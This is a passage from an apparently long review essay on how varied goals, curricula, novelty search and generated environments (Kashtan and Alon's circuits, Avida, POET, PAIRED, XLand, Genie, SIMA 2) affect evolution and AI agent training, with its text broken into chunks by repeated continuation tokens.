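*Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) tested whether a population reaches a goal sooner if the goal keeps changing. One of the systems tested was a logic circuit made of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Enough of these gates can compute any logical function. The circuit's genome is a string of bits that records how the gates connect.

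The same group used a typical goal in a follow-up study, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*:

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so the circuit should output 1 if x differs from y, w differs from z, or both. The four inputs have 16 possible combinations, and a circuit's fitness is the fraction it gets right. In one condition, the goal stayed fixed. In the other, the computer replaced one XOR with EQ, which outputs 1 when its inputs are the same, and kept switching between such versions every 20 generations. The Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* calls these *modularly varying goals* because each new goal combines the same kinds of subproblem in a different way. It reports that swapping the OR for an AND also produced a large speed-up.

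The speed-up is

S = T(fixed) / T(varying)

where T is the median number of generations that a population starting from random genomes takes to produce a perfect circuit. It might seem that a moving goal would only confuse the search, but on the hardest circuit goals S was about 95. Kashtan, Noor and Alon also tried other kinds of interruption:

| What alternated with the original goal | Speed-up on the hardest circuit goals |
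|---|---|
| Goals with shared subproblems | 95 ± 45 |
| A new random goal each time | 45 ± 20 |
| Periods with no selection | 2.5 ± 2 |
| The same random goal each time | Below 1 |

Periods without selection, which let the population drift, helped very little, so drift can't explain the large speed-ups. New random goals gave about half the benefit of related ones, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the gain on these circuits may therefore have come from the disruption caused by any new goal, and less from the parts that related goals share. This result may not be typical, since *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises the simulations as showing that random goals rarely speed up evolution.

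Kashtan and colleagues found in 2007 that harder goals gave larger speed-ups. The 2009 paper puts the relationship at roughly

S ∝ T(fixed)^0.7

with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. It follows that T(varying) grows only as the 0.3 power of T(fixed). If one goal takes 1,000 times as long as another when both are fixed, it should take only about eight times as long when the goals vary.

A speed-up that kept growing with the difficulty of the goal would help a designer greatly, but there is no good reason to trust the formula at the scale of evolution's own search. If the speed-up was about 1 for the easiest circuits and 100 for the hardest, the formula covers goals that differ in difficulty by a factor of about 700, and evolution's search was vastly larger.

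### Why a moving goal helps

Suppose a circuit evolving toward the goal (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z) gives the right output for 15 of the 16 input combinations, but every available mutation makes it worse, so it is stuck at a local optimum. If the goal changes to (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z), the correct output flips for the eight combinations in which w equals z, and the circuit's score falls to 7 or 9. Many mutations can improve a score that low, so selection moves the population toward different circuits. When the original goal returns, the population starts from those circuits and may avoid the local optimum.

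A new random goal can do this too. Related goals have a further advantage, because the part of the circuit that compares w with z is useful for both. If that part is separate from the rest, a mutation can change how the circuit compares x with y without damaging anything else, which is unlikely if the wiring is tangled. After many switches between goals, the population consists mostly of circuits with separate parts, or *modules*. Fixed goals nearly always produce tangled circuits, which are far more numerous than modular ones and often need fewer gates.

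The 2009 model shows the effect in a system simple enough to solve exactly. The system has two inputs and two outputs, and its first output is a × (first input) + b × (second input), where evolution adjusts a and b. Under one goal, inputs of 1 and 1 should give a first output of 1, which requires a + b = 1. Under the other, inputs of 1 and −1 should give 1, which requires a − b = 1. A small penalty, ε(a² + b²), favours small values of a and b.

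The system moves in whichever direction increases fitness fastest, as in gradient ascent. If the goal is fixed at a + b = 1, the system quickly reaches some combination that satisfies it, then slowly approaches the one with the smallest fitness penalty, a = b = ½. The rates of the two stages are 2(2 + ε) and 2ε, so with ε = 0.001 the second is about 2,000 times slower.

When the goals alternate, each one quickly moves the system towards its own set of solutions. The system soon reaches the only point the two sets share, a = 1 and b = 0. This is the modular solution, in which the first output depends only on the first input, and it takes both goals to determine it.

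In this model one solution satisfies both goals, whereas no circuit can satisfy both the XOR and the EQ versions. So the model explains how evolution escapes slow progress better than it explains how circuits learn to switch between goals. It may be closer than the circuits to the training of a modern AI system, whose input usually indicates the task, so that one set of parameters can satisfy every task. Kashtan and colleagues also show that if the goals alternate very fast, the system in effect climbs the average of the two fitness functions and still ends up near the modular solution. A designer who mixes related tasks in the same training batch might get this benefit without scheduling any switches.

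### Circuits prepared for new goals

Parter, Kashtan and Alon asked whether varied goals also make a population better at adapting later. After a few thousand generations of switching between goals, their circuits could meet each familiar goal quickly, often within one generation and with only one or two mutations. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times more generations and about five times more mutations when the goal changed.

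This comparison favours the varied populations, because they had encountered the goals before. Parter and colleagues found how the circuits retained this history. In one circuit, changes at two positions in the genome accounted for most of the adaptation, each switching a module between XOR and EQ. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart use the term *facilitated variation* for the general idea that an organism's construction makes random mutations unusually likely to produce something useful.

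A better test used goals new to both groups. The experimenters replaced one XOR, or the OR, with a function that had never appeared in that position, such as AND or NOR. Across 20 such goals, the varied populations adapted significantly faster. When the experimenters mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and let them compete, descendants of the varied ones took over in about 70 per cent of runs. The advantage was larger for harder goals. But when the new goal was a random function, the two kinds won about equally often.

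So the circuits had generalised, though within narrow limits. All the goals that gave them an advantage had the form

f( g(x, y), h(w, z) )

where f, g and h are functions of two inputs. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs can be written this way, which is less than 1 per cent. In the terms used for AI agents, this is in-domain generalisation. The variation taught the population that x belongs with y and w with z, which is useless if the next goal pairs x with w.

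The results were weaker in the group's other system, where the goal was to evolve an RNA molecule that folds into a given shape. Populations with varied goals adapted faster to new combinations of familiar shapes, but had no significant advantage when one of the shapes was new.

Circuits that adapted easily usually had more gates than the best circuit for any one goal. When the experimenters stopped switching goals and slightly favoured smaller circuits, the circuits' ability to produce useful variation declined within a few tens of generations. A designer who trains a system on varied tasks and then for a long time on a single one should check whether the system has similarly become less able to adapt.

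### Variety in different places

A designer might give different groups of learners different goals instead of changing the goal over time. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009) set up four local populations of circuits, with some migration between neighbours. In some runs all four populations had the same goal, and in others each had its own combination of XOR and EQ. In half of the conditions, they also wiped out one population every 100 generations and let migrants from neighbouring populations compete to replace it.

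The resulting modularity scores, where about zero means a tangled circuit and anything above 0.3 is typical of a modular one, were:

| | No extinctions | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal everywhere | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Different goals in different places | 0.16 | 0.40 |

This ablation is better than those in most studies of environments because it tests each factor with and without the other. Neither different goals nor extinctions had any effect alone, so an experimenter who added each one separately would have concluded that both were irrelevant.

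The family trees of the surviving circuits explain the result. Without extinctions, a surviving line moved to a new place less than once every 10,000 generations, so its goal rarely changed. With extinctions, it moved about once every 260 generations, usually to a place that had just been emptied. Variety helped only when the same line of descent had to cope with it. A designer who trains a hundred specialists, each in a different environment, exposes none of them to that variety.

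### Rewarding the simpler steps

In the experiments with changing goals, even a poor circuit got partial credit. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues examined what happens when partial credit is removed. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The original program was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself.

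A program received extra processing time, and so reproduced faster, if it performed one of nine logic functions on numbers from its environment. The simplest functions doubled the rate at which it received processing time. The most complex, EQU, which applies the EQ comparison to two 32-bit strings, multiplied that rate by 32. NAND was the programs' only logic instruction, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations, correctly arranged with instructions that move the data.

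EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, so they did not fail because they tried fewer programs. The reward for EQU was the same in both cases, but without rewards for the simpler functions, programs that had made some progress towards EQU no longer reproduced faster.

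Exactly which simpler functions were rewarded mattered much less. Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once for every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 per cent). With all the rewards in place it evolved in 46 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.076). A designer may therefore still succeed with one or two intermediate rewards missing. The experiment doesn't show how many more could be missing, because Lenski and colleagues never removed between three and seven of the eight.

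The programs reused code that had evolved for simpler functions. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which it needed for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Rewarding simpler functions may also have helped by giving later mutations more code to alter, since populations without those rewards tended to have shorter genomes.

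Fitness didn't always rise, even with so many rewards. Just before EQU appeared in that population, a mutation left the program unable to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals carried this version, but one of them produced the EQU program in the next step. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful lines depended on a harmful mutation in this way. If selection had eliminated every setback immediately, these lines would have had to evolve EQU another way.

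### When the goal points the wrong way

The fitness function can do much more harm if it consistently rewards the wrong steps. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. The obvious fitness function rewarded it for finishing a short straight-line distance from the exit.

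The difficult maze had dead ends that came close to the exit, while the correct route first led away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end scored better than one that had started along the correct route. Lehman and Stanley call such a fitness function *deceptive*. Their everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to escape.

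They compared this with *novelty search*, which takes no account of the exit when choosing which robots reproduce. It rewards a robot for finishing somewhere that other robots have not. For a robot that finishes at point x, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

where the neighbours are the finishing points of robots in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones that were novel in their time. The first robot to enter a dead end gets a high score. Once many have finished there, the score falls, and robots that go elsewhere do better. The search continues until some robot happens to reach the exit.

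All other settings were the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots:

| What determined reproduction | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked but took about 56,000 trials, compared with about 18,000 for rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing the parents at random.

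Novelty search had worked in large part because the maze's outer walls limited where a robot could finish, so its success does not show that designers should stop rewarding what they want. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering a little further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

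The experimenters had also decided what counted as different. They compared finishing positions, which works well for a maze because reaching a new position usually requires getting past some walls. It is much less clear what to compare if the aim is general intelligence, since a program that writes a different string of nonsense every time is always doing something new.

### Which steps to reward

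The results from Avida and the hard maze seem to support opposite advice because the rewards differed in how well they matched the route to the goal. In Avida, the simpler functions were useful components of EQU, and there were many ways to combine them. In the maze, closeness to the exit was a poor measure of progress.

A designer with a map could fix the maze's fitness function by measuring the remaining distance along the corridors. Dead ends would then score badly, and every step along the correct route would improve the score. But she would have to find the route first, which is easy for a maze but currently impossible for general intelligence.

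Lehman and Stanley make the same objection to training a learner through a planned series of tasks, and add that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify the right steps. The objection applies equally to Shulman and Bostrom's series of intelligence tests.

The experiments suggest ways to cope with partial knowledge. If a designer knows some useful components but not the order in which to acquire them, she can reward many of them at once, as in Avida. If she knows that tasks share components but not which intermediate results are useful, she can vary the tasks. If she suspects that her measure of progress is misleading, she can keep some learners that behave differently, even when they score badly for a while. None of these methods is guaranteed to work, and each depends on her judgement of what is useful, related or different.

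### From eleven gates to general intelligence

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to large AI systems. A typical circuit had about eleven gates and only 16 possible inputs, so the experimenters could check every answer and knew in advance how the goal divided into parts. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for general intelligence. Most AI systems also learn by gradient descent, which can adjust millions of parameters at once in a useful direction, whereas the genetic algorithms depended on helpful mutations. Gradient descent may therefore get stuck less often and gain little from a method that helps a search when it is stuck.

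The experiments also measured success differently from how a designer of general intelligence would. EQU is a single function, and a robot that reaches the exit of one maze may have learned little more than the turns in that maze. Only Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested how well their populations handled unfamiliar goals, and the advantage disappeared when the new goals had a different structure.

We estimated earlier that a designer needs about C/p of compute, where C is the compute needed for one attempt and p is the probability that her environment is of the right kind. These results mostly concern C. They show that a better sequence of goals or rewards can make the same search much faster, about a hundred times faster for the hardest circuits, or turn consistent failure into frequent success. They provide much less evidence about p, because the experimenters always knew exactly what they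 wanted to evolve.

Knowing the goal also made the intermediate steps easier to choose. Later systems such as POET are meant to reduce this dependence on the designer by generating new environments as their agents improve.

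## Agents trained in designed and generated worlds

Reinforcement learning in simulated worlds lets researchers study the same questions in much larger networks, most of which learn by gradient descent. Until a few years ago, nearly all of these agents started from random parameters and had learned nothing from human text, so their abilities had to come from the training environment or the network's design.

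### More levels of the same game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. The layout, graphics and enemy positions change from one level to the next. For each game, the researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and then tested them on new ones.

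Every agent practised for 200 million steps, or about 2 million steps per level with 100 levels and only 2,000 with 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did far worse on new levels than on those they had practised, as the maze memoriser did in the earlier example. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the *training* levels, even though the agent practised each one less. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an accidental curriculum, in which what the agent learns on levels that happen to be easy helps it with the harder ones. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

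The experimenters also tested agents without random levels. The agent always started on the same first level, moved to the same second level if it succeeded, and so on. Agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters shuffled the order, the agents showed they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents train in roughly this way on the older Atari games, which were the field's standard test for years.

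This is good evidence that training on more levels improves in-domain generalisation, because the experimenters changed the number of levels while keeping the game, the learner and the amount of practice the same. Each agent learned only one game, so the experiment doesn't test cross-domain generalisation. Larger networks generalised better from the same 500 levels, so a designer with a better learner may need fewer than 10,000.

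The choice of training levels matters as well as their number. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel had agents return more often to levels where their predictions of future reward had been badly wrong. Combining this with the best earlier method raised Procgen test scores by 76 per cent over ordinary training.

### Opponents that keep improving

An opponent that is also learning provides new problems without anyone having to design them. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and the seekers scored when one could. Nobody got any reward for touching a box. The teams went through six stages:

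1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. The hiders pushed boxes together to make a shelter.
3. The seekers moved a ramp to the shelter and climbed over the wall.
4. The hiders put the ramps out of reach before building the shelter.
5. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box in place before the seekers could use one.

Reaching the fourth stage took about 132 million games. The fifth depended on a quirk of the simulator that let an agent move while standing on a box and take the box with it. The researchers had not known this was possible.

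To test whether the stages reflected a growing understanding of tools, Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks that involved the same sorts of objects. The tasks included locking boxes in a certain order and remembering how many had gone past. They compared these agents with new ones and with agents that had earlier been rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three of the five tasks, but the advantage was small. They did slightly worse than the others at counting objects, and learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents that had never built one.

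That last result is surprising because these agents were best at building shelters. The researchers suspected that the skills were so entangled with the rest of the game that further training could not easily reuse them. Competition did produce a long series of increasingly hard problems, and the agents rewarded for novelty built nothing comparable to the shelters. But hundreds of millions of games barely helped with a closely related task in the same simulator, so competition alone is unlikely to be enough to produce general intelligence.

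### Worlds and walkers that develop together

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, creates new environments as its agents improve. Two of its four inventors, Lehman and Stanley, had also invented novelty search. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2019) start it with one walker on flat ground, and a computer then repeats these steps:

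1. It makes altered copies of the courses that walkers already handle well, for example with a wider gap.
2. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favours those least like earlier courses.
3. It trains each walker on its own course for a while.
4. It tries walkers on each other's courses, and whenever a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

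The fourth step lets walkers escape local optima. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on one knee. Its copy on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. When POET tested this upright walker on the flat ground, it moved faster than the original.

POET produced walkers that could complete very difficult courses, while direct training on the same courses failed. Wang and colleagues also tried a planned curriculum, which began on flat ground and added obstacles step by step until the course matched the target, but it failed on the hardest courses too. When they stopped POET from moving walkers between courses, it no longer solved courses of that difficulty.

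So the best preparation for a course was sometimes a different course that nobody would have included in a plan. This supports Lehman and Stanley's argument that planned steps are unreliable for ambitious goals. But the comparison somewhat favours POET, because POET had generated and solved the target courses itself. If the researchers had picked the targets, POET might never have reached them.

### Why PAIRED rewards regret

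POET's rule for "too hard" depends on thresholds that someone has to choose. A designer might instead train a second network to invent levels and reward it when the agent fails, but the easiest way for that network to make the agent fail is to produce impossible levels.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, which avoids this with a second agent. The method involves three networks. An *adversary* builds a level. A *protagonist*, the agent the designer wants to train, and an *antagonist* both play it several times. The computer then calculates

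regret = (antagonist's score) − (protagonist's score)

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Strictly, regret compares the protagonist's performance with that of the best possible agent, which is estimated using the antagonist's performance.

Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 otherwise, and the adversary can build three levels:

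| Level | Protagonist's average score | Antagonist's average score | Protagonist's failure rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Winding corridor | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Because the adversary is rewarded for regret, it builds the corridor, which the antagonist has shown to be solvable. Once the protagonist matches the antagonist's 90 per cent success rate there, the regret falls to zero and the adversary has to build something new. If it were rewarded for difficulty alone, it would build the walled-off exit every time, and the protagonist would learn nothing. In the experiments, protagonists trained against the regret-rewarded adversary did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or on the mazes that produced the most failures.

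The antagonist's skill limits the accuracy of the estimate. If the third level had an exit behind a door that neither agent had learned to open, its estimated regret would still be zero, and PAIRED would treat the level as impossible even though learning to solve it would be valuable.

True regret has a problem as well, because it can stay high on levels where the protagonist cannot improve. Suppose the exit is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can try only one. The best possible agent for that level goes straight to the correct door, while the protagonist can only guess, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can end up concentrating on such levels.

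Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that generating levels at random and replaying the ones with high estimated regret worked better than training an adversary, as PAIRED does. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues later found in *No Regrets* (2024) that the usual regret estimates tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than its true regret, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered.

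Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a simpler score that needs no antagonist, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The open room scores 0.05, the corridor 0.24 and the walled-off exit 0. This method beat the regret-based methods on several sets of tasks where an attempt either succeeds or fails. It has the same weakness as PAIRED, because a useful level that the agent never solves also scores zero.

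All these methods choose among levels that some generator can already produce. They reduce the time spent on useless levels, but they cannot add tasks outside the generator's range, such as a language task when the adversary can only place walls.

### A very large pool of games

Procgen varied only the levels within each game, while DeepMind's XLand (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021) also varied the game itself. An XLand task combines a 3D landscape, objects, other players and a goal, such as putting a purple ball near a yellow pyramid or staying out of an opponent's sight. In the last stage of training, each agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes, taking 200 billion steps in total.

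The training program chose these tasks by comparing the learner's performance on each candidate with that of a simple control agent. It kept the tasks that the learner was starting to do but had not mastered. Agents trained without this filter did worse.

The finished agents made some progress on almost every computer-generated test task, apart from a few that were impossible even for people. They also managed some games that people had written for the test, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Often they had no specific skill for a new game and kept moving things around until the goal happened to be satisfied, then stopped. This strategy is general, but it works only where mistakes do little harm and the agent can tell when it has succeeded, two conditions that XLand's designers built into it.

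*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced the *Adaptive Agent*, or AdA. AdA's tasks have hidden rules. For example, some pairs of objects may turn into a third object when they touch, and the agent has to discover which pairs by trying them. It gets several attempts at each task. Its parameters stay fixed, but its memory carries over between attempts. On 30 hand-written tasks it had never seen, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did.

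This set-up fits Dunlap and Stephens's rule for when change favours learning. The hidden rules differ between tasks, so a fixed habit helps little. But they stay the same across attempts at one task, so what the agent learns on the first attempt is still true on the third.

DeepMind also changed the ingredients of AdA's training one at a time:

- **Task pool:** Agents that trained on billions of different tasks adapted better than agents that trained on hundreds of millions.
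- **Curriculum:** Two methods of choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability both did much better than choosing at random.
- **Memory:** A transformer adapted better than networks with older kinds of memory, and longer memory helped.

These ablations are among the best available to an environment designer. They suggest that even a pool of hundreds of millions of tasks was too small, and that variety helps much less if the agent meets the tasks in a bad order or can't remember what it just tried. The memory result also shows that the ability depended on the network as well as the environment, because the same billions of tasks produced weaker agents when the network was worse at using its experience.

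But the test tasks all came from XLand, with its physics, objects and types of goal. AdA's speed at learning new rules is very impressive, but it is in-domain generalisation. AdA can only move, look around and handle objects, so nobody could have tested it on a subject such as algebra to see whether training had improved its general intelligence.

### Random machines

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a more varied world in *Kinetix*, though only in two dimensions. Each task is a collection of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one while keeping it away from the red ones, but the task can be a robot arm, a walking machine, a simple video game or a set of parts that does nothing interesting.

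The researchers trained a network on tens of millions of randomly generated tasks, using p(1 − p) to choose among them, and tested it on 74 tasks designed by people. It solved some of these without further training. After some training on a hand-designed task, it generally did much better than a network trained only on that task, and it solved some tasks that the other network never solved.

This is better evidence of transfer than the hide-and-seek tests, because training on randomly assembled machines helped agents operate machines that people had designed for a purpose. It also slightly supports the easy-paths hypothesis, at least for skill with simple machines, since nobody had to decide which machines would teach useful skills. But the designers supplied the physics, the parts and a goal that makes sense for every task, and all the tests used the same ones.

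### Is endless novelty enough?

Jeff Clune, one of POET's inventors, proposed in 2019 to make this kind of search the main route to general AI. *AI-GAs* (for AI-generating algorithms) describes a system with three parts, one that searches for network architectures, one that searches for learning algorithms, and one that generates learning environments. Clune argued from the history of machine learning, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. He thought the usual approach, in which researchers find all the building blocks of intelligence and then work out how to combine them, might be extremely difficult because there could be hundreds of blocks.

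Clune acknowledged that his approach, like rerunning evolution, would need a great deal of computing power, but he hoped that better algorithms would make up for this. The third part, which had received the least research, would have to supply the knowledge the designer lacks.

Clune wanted the environment generator to be *Darwin-complete*, meaning that it could in principle produce any type of environment. Such a generator could make the right environments, but also all the useless ones. If the hard-paths hypothesis is correct, almost all the environments it could make are useless, and a larger space of environments only makes the search longer unless something guides it.

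Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that endless invention is a necessary feature of any superhuman AI. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th thing after studying the first t. The system is open-ended if two conditions hold:

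- **Novelty:** However much the observer has studied, something still to come will be harder to predict: for every t and T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** Studying more of the series always helps: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing static fails the second condition, because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame. A research field in which people keep making discoveries meets both conditions.

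The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended is then quite plausible, but mostly because of what the words mean. A system that could never surprise us with something we can learn from would hardly count as superhuman. But it doesn't follow that its *training environment* has to be open-ended, since a fixed library might be enough to produce a mind that makes endless discoveries.

The definition also doesn't require the output to be useful. A program could keep inventing alphabets, each with more letters than the last and some shapes borrowed from earlier ones. Studying these alphabets would help an observer predict the next one, but an observer who stopped studying would predict later ones less and less well. The program would satisfy both conditions for as long as it ran, yet an agent trained on its output would become very good at alphabets and not necessarily at anything useful.

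Something similar happened with POET. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues counted how many new courses the system had both invented and solved. The count levelled off for the original POET, but with a more flexible way of generating terrain it was still rising when the experiment ended. The newer courses were stranger and more difficult, but the agents were still learning to walk over bumpy ground.

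Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer to decide what is interesting, so a training program needs something to make that judgement. OMNI, introduced by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune in 2023, uses a language model. It favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing quickly. It also gives the language model a list of what the agent can already do and has it pick out which of the remaining tasks would be interesting to learn next. If the agent can already collect one piece of wood, the model will probably classify collecting five pieces as boring and making a pickaxe as interesting.

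Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in a simplified version of Minecraft with a few worthwhile tasks among many repetitive or impossible ones. Agents trained with OMNI learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the language model write the program for each new environment and its reward.

The researchers decided in advance which tasks were worthwhile, and the language model's judgments largely matched theirs, as one would expect of a model trained on human writing. Relying on those judgments saves real effort, but what people find interesting may not be what produces general ability, and the experiment can't show whether it is. OMNI is also a different kind of shortcut, because human text supplies the criteria for what is worth learning and the environment generator no longer has to rediscover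 them.

### Worlds drawn one frame at a time

POET and XLand can only rearrange parts that programmers wrote. Learned world generators remove this limit. They are neural networks that predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's latest action, so they can in principle show anything that resembles their training videos. Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2, which turns a single picture into a playable 3D world, and argued that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back general agents, a problem similar to Ngo's bottleneck.

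In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a version that generates a world from a written description and runs in real time at 24 frames a second. They said its worlds stayed consistent for "a few minutes", but according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, Google later told game developers that the limit was around one minute, after which the scene lost coherence. Agents could also perform only a restricted range of actions, and worlds with several agents were unreliable (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*), which would rule out a game of hide-and-seek.

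Genie 4 appeared in a research preview on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and better physics. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports a two-minute limit, double that of Genie 3.

Two minutes is very short for learning to plan. At 24 actions a second, an agent can take 2,880 actions in that time, while finding a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs an accurate model of its world only if its goals have many steps, and an agent can't pursue such goals in a world that lasts only two minutes.

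The simulated physics may also be wrong. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation, as the seekers that rode on boxes did.

Varying a simulator's properties during training can help compensate for its errors. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation and then connected it to a real robot hand. No simulator matched the real hand exactly, so the training program varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties, and widened the ranges whenever the network performed well enough. The real hand completed 6 out of 10 easier scrambles and 2 out of 10 of the hardest. The network learned only to handle the cube, because a conventional program chose which faces to turn. The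 result is evidence of transfer from simulation to the real world, but within a single task.

Agents can also learn inside a generated copy of a game and then play the real one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, which learned to predict Minecraft from recorded play and then practised only in its own predictions. It was the first agent to find diamonds in the real game without having practised there, though it succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. It needed 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings. So a generated world can be accurate enough to teach an agent something true about the original, at least for a game with simple rules.

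Google DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 with robots. A language model split tasks into steps and Genie simulated them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. Simulating the steps is easier than showing that a robot performs them better afterwards.

### SIMA 2

A Genie world has no tasks or score, so it is only part of a training environment. The SIMA Team (2025) added both in *SIMA 2*. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It appears to be the latest version, and DeepMind still mentioned SIMA as an agent that could train in Genie 4's worlds.

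Unlike the agents in XLand or Kinetix, SIMA 2 started as a language model, a small version of Gemini. Its developers trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning, in seven commercial games and three research worlds. Before this training, the same small model completed only 3.2 per cent of the test tasks in those worlds, and a larger Gemini 7.0 per cent, so what they had learned from text and pictures was not enough to act well there. After it, SIMA 2 did nearly as well as experienced human players.

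The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks of only two. It also clearly outperformed SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024. Both games were hard for people new to them, who on their first attempts completed about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

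It is hard to say how much of this came from the training worlds. SIMA 2 had a different starting network from SIMA 1, more kinds of data and additional reinforcement learning, and the SIMA Team attributes much of the Minecraft result to Gemini's general knowledge. To measure transfer, the team would have to test Gemini without the SIMA training in the two new games, but the published scores for that version cover only the ten training worlds. Since it did so badly there, practice with a mouse and keyboard probably did carry over to the new games.

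In a further experiment, SIMA 2 improved without human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, another copy of Gemini scored video of each attempt out of 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, it passed fewer than a quarter at first and eventually passed all of them.

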